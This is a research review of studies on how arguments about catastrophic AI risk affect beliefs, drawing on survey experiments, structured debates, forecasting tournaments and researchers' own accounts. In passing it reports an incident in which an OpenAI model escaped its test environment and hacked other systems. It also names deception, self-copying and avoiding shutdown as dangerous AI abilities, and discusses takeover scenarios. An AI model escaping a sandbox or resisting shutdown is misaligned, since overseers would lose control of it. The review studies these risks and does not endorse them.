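The reason is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose two groups have *n* people each, and their true averages differ by *d* standard deviations. The difference that a study observes will vary by chance, with a standard error of about √(2/*n*). To pass the usual 5% test for significance, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, which is the usual standard for a reliable study, the true difference has to be a further 0.84 standard errors out. Therefore *d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*), and rearranging gives:

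*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

The table applies this to Field's statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, on which the answers had a standard deviation of 1.19 points.

| True effect (standard deviations) | Shift on the five-point scale | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.0 | 22 |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 28 |
| 0.50 | 0.6 | 63 |
| 0.20 | 0.24 | 392 |
| 0.12 | 0.14 | 1,089 |

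If all 111 participants had finished, each group would have had about 28 people, enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.75. Only 87 got past the reading, which left about 22 per group, so an effect had to be about 0.85 to be reliably detected. An effect that large is an average shift of a whole point, such as from "neutral" to "agree", after less than five minutes of reading. The last row is the average effect of a consensus message on belief in the pooled experiments on the public.

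The calculation somewhat understates what Field's study could detect, because it ignores the answers people gave before reading. Accounting for those answers removes much of the variation between individuals. If people's answers before and after reading had a correlation of 0.8, which is a guess, 141 people per group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.2, and Field could have detected an effect of about 0.5 with groups of 22. An effect of 0.5 would still be very large for a short text.

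Without that adjustment, about 1,570 people would have to complete a test of four readings for it to detect an effect of 0.2. At Field's response and completion rates, that would take about 20,000 invitations, roughly as many as AI Impacts sent for its 2023 survey. A test of one warning against one control text would need half as many invitations.

Besides the sample size, dropout may have skewed the results. Twenty-four people left before the last part of the survey, and if an irritating warning drove away more of them than the WIRED story did, the remaining groups were no longer comparable. Agreement with some statements also had little room to rise, since 77% of respondents already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

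### Newcomers and experts at the Harvard talk

The Harvard event in March 2026 produced a clearer shift. Among the 89 people who answered both questionnaires, the average estimate of the probability of catastrophe rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. After the event, Kestin and Soares asked attendees how much they had previously heard or read about the arguments, and those who had known little changed their estimates the most on average. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

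| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments in the conversation. For example, Kestin had asked whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. Someone who knows how these models work might well take this point seriously.

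They call the finding tentative, and it rests on two people, who lowered their answers by about 20 points on average. If experts who change their minds are equally likely to move up or down, two out of two will move down a quarter of the time. It is better evidence that none of the ten experts moved up. If they had been as easy to move as the people who knew a little, the chance of that would be about 1 in 10,000. But if they had been like the people who had heard a great deal, it would be about 1 in 12, so the experts may have differed little from other well-informed members of the audience.

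A simpler explanation than the counterarguments is that the experts may have already taken the arguments into account, so hearing them again gave them no reason to raise their estimates. Eight of the ten gave the same answer before and after the evening, which is consistent with this explanation.

These people described themselves as experts in the arguments about AI risk, so they could have been philosophers, journalists or keen readers rather than machine learning researchers. The timing of the question is also a weakness, because people whom the talk had just persuaded might feel in hindsight that they had known little beforehand. That would make newcomers seem easier to persuade than they were.

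There was no control group, so it's hard to say how much of the newcomers' shift came from the talk. If they had only been unsure of their answers, some would have moved down, and none of the 15 did. But a wish to please the speaker would push everyone the same way, and newcomers may feel it more than people with settled opinions. The size of the change is also imprecise because respondents chose among seven ranges. Someone who went from 39% to 41% counted as rising by 20 points, while someone who went from 41% to 59% counted as unchanged.

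Even if the talk caused the whole shift, this audience was already sympathetic. Before the talk, 93% thought that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and afterwards 96% did. A department seminar would draw a more sceptical audience.

### Hearing the other side

Soares was the only advocate on stage and could answer each counterargument that Kestin raised. At a Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, by contrast, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and two opponents argued against them. The opponents were Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. About 67% of the audience agreed with Bengio and Tegmark beforehand. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* reports a 3-point swing to LeCun and Mitchell, who won under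 the debate's rules.

According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a discussion of the debate, 92% of the audience said at the start that they could change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, and some people may not have sent in their votes later. If a slightly different group voted the second time, a 3-point swing could appear without anybody changing their mind.

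PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a short news summary, describes a survey of about 570 members of the public. Participants who saw arguments for AI risk alongside counterarguments lowered their estimates of the danger more often than they raised them. Those who saw the arguments alone were slightly more likely to raise their estimates, by 1.3% on average. A one-sided text that works in a survey may have less effect on machine learning researchers, who usually hear both sides.

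### Tone, speaker and substance

Tests on the public can't show how specialists would react, but they are large enough to compare ways of presenting the danger. Johanna's Oxford master's study, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles on the risks of advanced AI. One article was frightening, one was hopeful about efforts to reduce the danger, and one moved from fear to hope.

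The frightening article raised people's estimates of the danger most. About 9% of its readers rated existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's. But readers found the article less credible than the others, and this limited its effect. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences between the three could have been due to chance. Johanna attributes the hopeful article's success partly to readers thinking that regulation would work.

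The study used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the articles could explain the differences. Johanna also warns that it tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Still, the loss of credibility fits the pilot, in which researchers complained about the emphasis on fear. Specialists can check a frightening claim against what they know, so they may lose trust in it faster than the public does.

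Style may matter less than content. Many researchers object to describing AI in human terms, for example as "thinking" or "deciding". In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had participants read about language models or recommendation systems in either human or plainer terms. The wording made little or no difference to participants' views of AI.

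A separate group of 97 people read excerpts on catastrophic and other severe risks. Hou and colleagues report the results as Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit a change in views than no change. After reading, people believed less strongly that AI is good for society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and had less confidence in safety testing (about 37). The data were inconclusive on whether views changed about people losing control of AI, the question closest to the argument for catastrophe. The excerpts may therefore have made readers gloomier about AI in general without convincing them of that argument.

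The result on safety testing is less secure than it looks because participants answered different questions about testing before and after the reading. The second set may have been more likely to draw pessimistic answers. The question about society was the same both times. Hou and colleagues measured the change within this group but did not compare it with the change among people who read the neutral texts.

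The outlet may also matter. In April 2023, Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* tested seven articles and videos on 350 Americans, 50 for each. The Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of existential risks, asked participants to rank three events that could cause human extinction, both before and after seeing an item. AI became more prominent in the answers of 52% of those who read an article from The Economist, compared with around 30% of those who saw items from Fox News, which fewer participants trusted.

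The items differed in content as well as outlet, and the test had no control group. A Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the book that Soares presented at Harvard, raised the average estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 points, while one by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy in the same magazine raised it by about 4. Trust in the magazine can't explain that gap.

### Concrete dangers

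*From Catastrophic to Concrete* measured preferences between messages, and existential risk was the weakest theme. Respondents repeatedly saw four of 18 messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act. This method ranks messages well because people can't call everything compelling. But it always puts some message last, even if all 18 work, and it can't show whether any message changed a belief. The paper, whose writers include staff of an organisation that campaigns on AI, suggests that existential risk did badly because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and have no personal experience of such a disaster. The study didn't test any of these explanations. Machine learning researchers work with exponential trends every day, so the second explanation should apply less to them.

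A real incident can supply some of the missing experience. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, summer 2026) reported on two rounds of focus groups run by a message-testing consultancy. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The first script relied on warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. These convinced liberals fairly well but did not convince conservatives. The second script replaced the warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Many participants were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

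The second script also differed in other ways, such as acknowledging that the danger sounds like science fiction. Engagious gives no figures for the size of the change, and the people in the second round may have been more worried to begin with. The comparison script, which was optimistic about technology, contained arguments that the consultancy itself calls weak. Most participants had not heard of the incident, whereas machine learning researchers probably had. Researchers would also be quicker to ask how the test was set up and whether the same thing could happen elsewhere.

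### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Some researchers object to talk of extinction because they think it draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing, such as bias and misinformation. Worries about these nearer harms were common in the open answers to the UCL survey. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, all about existential risks, all about present harms or all about AI's benefits. A control group read none.

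Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

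In the second experiment, by contrast, headlines about extinction lowered people's ratings of how serious present harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, which makes some false positives likely, and after they corrected for this, the result fell just short of statistical significance. In the third and largest experiment, the headlines raised the ratings by 0.11 points, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

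The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people stop worrying about present harms. Critics also worry that extinction talk draws limited news coverage and research funding away from those harms, and an online survey of individual readers can't show how coverage or funding is divided.

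## Structured debate between people who disagree about AI risk

In 2022 and 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute paid people who disagreed about AI risk to argue with each other for weeks or months. Most of them finished with views close to the ones they started with, even though the debates gave them much more time and opportunity to respond than a reading or talk, which is usually over within an hour.

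### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. They estimated the chance that each of several dangers would cause human extinction by 2100, and answered shorter-range questions on topics such as AI progress.

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview, one of the organisers describes the four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and finally each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners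 received cash prizes.

The AI experts' typical estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points entirely because the experts became less worried, since the superforecasters also lowered their estimate. The experts' estimate was about 12 times the superforecasters' at the start and about 8 times at the end.

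Karger concludes that persuasion "was largely a wash". He thinks the experts may have been responding to news about growing interest in AI safety, and he distrusts the statistical test that found the convergence significant, because it treats the forecasts as independent.

In one exchange, an expert based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster asked why anyone should trust one philosopher's opinion. Neither persuaded the other. Other exchanges went better, usually when someone pointed out a fact that the other person had overlooked.

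The experts and the superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid, at about 0.004%, so the experts were not more alarmed by every danger. The two sides also had fairly similar expectations of what AI would be able to do. The experts expected advanced AI, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the superforecasters expected it by 2060. They disagreed more about how AI would change the world. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2 to 3%.

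### Why so few minds changed

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the result would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence by Bayes' rule. They think participants more likely looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely when no outcome would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

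However, someone with an unbiased belief in accelerating progress would show the same pattern. An exponential curve looks almost flat at the start, so people who expect one can agree with people who expect a straight line about the next three years and still disagree greatly about 2100. Karger makes a similar point in the interview.

The most worried participants also overestimated how worried other people were about the long-run risk from AI. This is rare direct evidence about what people think others believe. If machine learning researchers make the same mistake, the most worried among them may overestimate how close their colleagues are to agreeing with them.

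Low engagement is another possible explanation. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was not enough to absorb them. The organisers did not require anyone to discuss for a set number of hours, and no moderator identified the points where two people were stuck.

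Another possible explanation is that the sides had no early way to test their views. People who disagreed about the risk of extinction made surprisingly similar short-range forecasts, so almost nothing that happened in the next few years could show who was right. The Institute designed its next project to test the last two explanations.

### Eight weeks of arguing in pairs

An adversarial collaboration is a project in which people who disagree have to describe each other's positions fairly and say what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports on one that ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament, all of whom had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists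 who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended some of them.

The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the concerned participants. The two groups argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's views. The design gave more time to the case for worry than to the case against it, because the sceptics also read a series of essays on why this century could be decisive for humanity, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk.

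| Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's odds of catastrophe were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times more likely if the danger is real than if it is not. Eight weeks of argument moved the sceptics as much as evidence 1.2 times more likely if the danger is real.

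The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three said they did so because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, and one of these three dropped from 60% to 30%. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. A fifth had shifted some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and the sixth gave no reason.

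The fifth person's change shows how narrow the question was. Rosenberg and colleagues counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion. An AI taking permanent control of a large, living human population would not have counted, although people who worry about AI risk also fear that outcome. The definition explains only some of the disagreement, however. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 32%, while the sceptics' was 1%.

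Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the disagreement either. When asked for the other side's best arguments, both groups gave lists close to the ones that side had written. But a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own first argument was that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. Each side was treating its own expected outcome as the default, which makes the other side's case look like a long chain of unlikely steps.

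### Questions that would change a person's mind

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted questions that would be settled by 2030. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas and collected forecasts on the best few dozen. For each question, people estimated the probability that the answer would be yes, and the probability of catastrophe if it was.

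A good crux needs to have a big effect and a fair chance of happening. Suppose a sceptic puts catastrophe at 0.1%. They give a 1% chance that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If that happened, they would raise their estimate to 1%. Their estimates for the two cases have to average out to 0.1%, so if it does not happen their estimate should be:

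(0.1% − 0.01 × 1%) ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.09%

The finding would make this sceptic ten times as worried, but they are 99% sure that their estimate will be 0.09% in 2030 instead. The same arithmetic limits how much any confident person can expect a crux to change their mind. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give themselves more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

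The table gives each group's median answers to some of the questions. The medians come from different people, so they don't average out exactly as one person's answers should.

| By 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: catastrophe if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: catastrophe if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respected alignment researchers change their views on AI risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
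| Superforecasters change their views on AI risk | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1.00% / 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1.00% / 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages more than 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

The METR question narrowed the disagreement most. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning its answer should reduce the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%. People often argue about faster economic growth, AI writing successful apps and academic reviews, and governments requiring tests of new models, but none of these would have changed the view of the median person in either group.

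Most of the questions that mattered to one side did not matter to the other. The concerned participants cared about progress in alignment research. The sceptics wanted to know whether anyone was developing technology that could kill everybody, and whether AI systems had been caught seeking power in harmful ways. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations would shift their views. Some of the researchers Gates interviewed had said the same about examples from current systems. Answering a sceptic's doubts with more theory, or a worried person's with reassuring economic statistics, probably addresses the wrong uncertainty.

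For each group, the most informative question due to be settled by 2030 was whether people it trusted would change their minds. These were leading alignment researchers for the concerned group and other superforecasters for the sceptics. This could be group loyalty, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign that surprising evidence had turned up. The table doesn't show which explanation is right. Either would help explain why respected local doctors succeeded in the medical trials.

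### Agreement over a thousand years

The two sides' forecasts were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms: extinction caused by AI, a halving of the population, or human well-being falling below 4 out of 10. The median estimate of the chance of at least one of these was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. The groups also agreed that AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work by 2100. The concerned group put the chance at 88% and the sceptics at 90%.

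Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the history of other species, many of which died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived.

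The agreement may be partly due to the question. It covered a thousand years, in which almost anything could happen, and it counted low well-being, a much milder outcome than extinction. The two groups may have had different disasters in mind when they gave similar numbers.

Some of the people labelled sceptics also took the danger seriously. One said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. On whether to act, they may have been closer to the concerned participants than either group was to someone who thinks AI risk is science fiction. Karger wonders whether the Institute should have looked for agreement on policy instead of on probabilities.

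### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% probability and the experts 8.6%. Across this and three other tests of AI, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

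Across all 38 questions, however, the experts were about as accurate as the other group, and both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Participants' accuracy also had almost no relation to their views on long-run risk, so the results don't show whose estimates of extinction risk to trust.

The Institute's account compares old forecasts with outcomes but gives no new extinction estimates from the same people, so it can't show whether the surprises changed anyone's mind. The adversarial collaboration gives some reason to doubt that they did, because its sceptics put the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% whether or not AI passed a test of programming ability by 2030. They already expected very capable machines, so faster progress supported a claim they mostly accepted.

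### Three rounds of anonymous ratings

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which people answer a questionnaire again after seeing the group's answers. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. They gave reasons for their ratings, read other people's anonymous responses, and could then revise their own.

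On average, the experts estimated a 21.5% chance that, without new safeguards, AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons, would cause catastrophic harm within five years. "Catastrophic" here included a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, so a very expensive cyberattack could qualify. The tournament's 3% figure was for extinction, so the two estimates cover quite different events.

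Saeri and colleagues chose the method partly because anonymity reduces conformity and deference to status. They also expected the rounds to remove disagreements that arise only because people understand a definition differently. But their headline results are averages for the whole panel, which don't show how far anyone moved between rounds. An average can stay the same while everyone shifts towards the middle.

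Experts may also change their ratings without being persuaded by the reasons they read. Anonymity spares them the embarrassment of disagreeing with a famous colleague, but an expert who sees that most of the panel chose a higher rating may still raise their own because they doubt their judgement. That can be sensible if the others know more. To separate this effect from persuasion, a study could show half of the panel only the ratings and the other half the ratings with the reasons. If both halves changed their ratings equally, the reasons probably persuaded nobody.

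### Few machine learning researchers took part

The tournament's expert sample included well-published AI researchers, but also specialists in other risks and general researchers from think tanks. Its AI group had about 30 people. Peter McCluskey, a participant quoted by Rosenberg and colleagues, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. The Delphi panel was also mixed, with specialists in law, policy and security as well as computer scientists.

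In the adversarial collaboration, most of the sceptics were generalists, and some said that technical questions about AI were beyond them. The technical experts were mostly on the concerned side. The project therefore included at most two people of the kind campaigners often have in mind, machine learning researchers who think the warnings are exaggerated. Such a researcher might be persuaded more easily than a superforecaster when an argument depends on how AI systems work, or might find flaws in it that a superforecaster would miss. They would also have more to lose by changing their mind.

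Self-selection could have affected the results in both directions. Three superforecasters told Karger that they did not want to join the tournament because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. He thinks the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them.

Scientists in other fields report more change in beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scientists who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of these scientists had run studies with their opponents and learned when each theory held, whereas the participants arguing about AI shared only forecasts and arguments, not new experiments.

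## Case reports: researchers who changed their minds, open letters and AI misbehaviour

Most participants in the paid debates barely changed their views, but several prominent researchers have changed their minds about AI risk outside any study and explained why. Others heard the same arguments and kept their views. These accounts can suggest causes to test in experiments, but nobody controlled what the researchers heard, and we mostly have only their word for what persuaded them.

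### Four people who became more worried

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. In interviews that spring, he mostly attributed this change to surprising AI capabilities. A Google language model could explain why a joke was funny, and GPT-4 seemed to know far more than any person although it had far fewer connections than a human brain. He concluded that computers might learn better than brains do, partly because many copies of one model can pool what they learn.

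Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, began warning of extinction at about the same time. He also attributed his change of mind to a surprising advance in AI, the release of ChatGPT, though he had known the arguments for years. In an August 2023 blog post, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he suggested that researchers find these arguments hard to take in because they want to feel good about their work, and it is painful to think that something they have spent their lives on could do great harm. He has also said that thinking about his grandson's future made the risks harder to ignore.

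This resembles identity-protective cognition, although Bengio describes a threat to a person's pride more than to their standing in a group. He is also explaining why he used to be wrong. A sceptic could explain his present view just as easily, for instance by saying that fear for his grandson makes him overestimate the danger, and neither explanation shows whether the danger is real.

Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and immediately announced he would turn to AI safety. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he predicts that AI will be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He has stopped taking graduate students because he worries he would be preparing them for careers that may not exist. AI systems had begun proving serious results early in 2026,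 and in May an OpenAI system disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

His worry began before those advances. According to Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, it grew over about a decade as neural networks improved, and in 2025 he co-wrote a classification of ways AI could kill everyone or nearly everyone with Andrew Critch, a friend from maths camp who works on AI safety. The advances of 2026 may explain why he acted when he did, but the medal may too. Quanta Magazine reports that he has reconsidered his career after every big success, and that he gave up projects he enjoyed to win the medal.

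Timothy Gowers, a British mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1998, gives the most detailed account of the four in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He writes that he had always been more anxious about climate change, and that part of him had actively resisted thinking about AI risk because he feared he would have to act on what he found. He wondered how he could face his baby grandson if he came to believe there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years and didn't make a big effort to reduce that risk. He compares this to never having read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*, because people had told him that nobody could read it and go on eating meat.

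Gowers had already heard the case for AI risk from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its best-known advocates, in a three-hour conversation recorded in January 2025 but never released. Gowers mainly argued then that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He now calls his arguments from that time "layer-1", meaning the first objections people think of, which others have long had replies to.

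More than a year and a half later, Tsimerman asked Gowers to join the advisory panel of a new safety institute. Gowers agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be and decided he should think harder about it. He then read about the more disturbing details of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. At a conference dinner, the mathematician Jessica Wang gave him the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, which he finished within a day and found better than he had expected.

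Gowers names an invitation, time to think, an incident and a gift from a colleague, all within a few months. He took on a role before he shared Tsimerman's level of concern, whereas people usually expect belief to come before action. He remains unsure and says he isn't trying to persuade anyone of a particular probability. A questionnaire that covered only his estimate of the risk might have missed most of what changed.

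Neither mathematician was a machine learning researcher when he became concerned. Their accounts are evidence about able outsiders whose work AI had started to overtake, and machine learning researchers may react differently to success in their own field.

### People who heard the same arguments

LeCun saw the same advances as Hinton and Bengio, and knew the arguments for AI risk well. In 2019 he debated them publicly on Facebook with Stuart Russell, and Bengio joined in. Russell made the instrumental argument, using the example of a machine told to fetch coffee. LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without adding terms to keep it safe, and that engineers would correct a misbehaving machine long before it became dangerous.

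That year LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador also argued in Scientific American that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. In their view, humans have that urge because they evolved as social animals that compete for rank, and nobody needs to build it into a machine. LeCun has since argued that language models don't understand the physical world and can't plan properly, so improving them will not lead to human-level intelligence.

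This last view helps explain why the same event can persuade one expert and not another. Hinton took GPT-4 as a sign that general intelligence was near. Someone who thinks language models cannot lead to general intelligence will conclude from GPT-4 only that they can improve further than expected before they stall. The two sides disagree about whether this progress leads to general intelligence, so more of it may not bring them together until it produces something that LeCun's view rules out.

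In a 2019 New York Times response to Russell's book on AI risk, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute doubted that a machine could be clever enough to outwit humanity yet pursue a goal in a way that any person would see as absurd. She argued that human intelligence is bound up with common sense, values and goals, and can't be increased while the rest stays fixed. At the Munk Debate she called the extinction scenarios speculative. Those who worry about AI risk reply that a machine could understand what people want without wanting it too, as a con artist does with his victims.

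When the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI in May 2023, several researchers explained why it hadn't persuaded them. The machine learning teacher Andrew Ng wrote in *Existential Risk?*, a letter in his newsletter, that he respected some of the scientists who had signed. But he found their arguments vague and thought they amounted to saying that extinction could happen, which nobody can disprove. The signatories' reputations led him to consider the claim but not to accept it.

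In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Lazar, Howard and Narayanan accepted that AI is dangerous but thought that the greatest risks come from the people who control it. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Lajoie, Sridhar and their co-authors argued that AI depends on people to mine its materials, make its chips and run its power stations, so an AI that wiped us out would destroy itself. This argument is strong for present systems but weaker for a future in which robots could do those jobs.

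Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar both work at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. They had more access than almost anyone to Bengio, a respected local colleague who had changed his mind. In the medical trials, respected local doctors did change what their colleagues did. Two cases can't show that relying on respected colleagues fails with AI risk, but they show that closeness to a famous convert isn't enough to persuade someone.

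### Why remembered reasons are weak evidence

People are often wrong about what influenced them. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Of these, 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% chose the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. Likewise, a researcher who credits an argument for changing their mind may have overlooked the effect of a colleague's tone of voice or a bad week at work.

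People can also misremember what they used to believe. In a 1973 study, George Goethals and Richard Reckman measured high-school students' opinions on school busing, then changed many of those opinions through a group discussion. When the students tried to recall their original answers, they remembered them as much closer to their new opinions than they had been. Someone who slowly became worried about AI could therefore remember always having been a little worried, while a person who prefers a good story might remember a more sudden conversion than took place.

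Published accounts also come from an unrepresentative group of researchers. Suppose 1,000 researchers read a book about AI risk and 10 become much more worried. If five of those 10 write about it and none of the other 990 do, a reader will find five essays crediting the book, even though it had this effect on only 1% of its readers. Journalists add to this bias, because a famous scientist who has changed sides makes a better story than one who hasn't.

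People who changed their minds cited capability surprises, respected signatories and worried colleagues as causes, but each of these was also present for someone who did not change. So none of them is sufficient, although any might matter for people who already hold certain views. Gowers's case also suggests that the same arguments can have little effect at one time and more at another, when the listener has a reason to think them through.

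### Public warnings and private beliefs

Public warnings about AI are poor natural experiments. A natural experiment is an event that researchers did not arrange but that exposes some people and not others, so comparing the two groups is nearly as good as running a trial. But nearly everyone in the field hears a public warning at once, other news arrives in the same weeks, and nobody measured opinions just beforehand. If many people voice concern after a warning, they may have changed their minds, or they may already have been concerned and now feel safe to say so.

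The second effect can be large. Suppose ten colleagues all privately think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe. One will say so only if something prompts her. The next will speak up once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. Nobody speaks until the first colleague resigns with a public letter, and within a month all ten have spoken. To an outsider, it looks as if many of them changed their minds, though they all still think the chance is 10%.

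The Center for AI Safety introduced its one-sentence statement in 2023 by saying that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to make the number of concerned experts common knowledge. The campaign was therefore about people's beliefs about what other people believe. The median estimates of catastrophe in the Expert Survey were the same before and after the statement, which fits the idea that it changed what people said more than what they thought.

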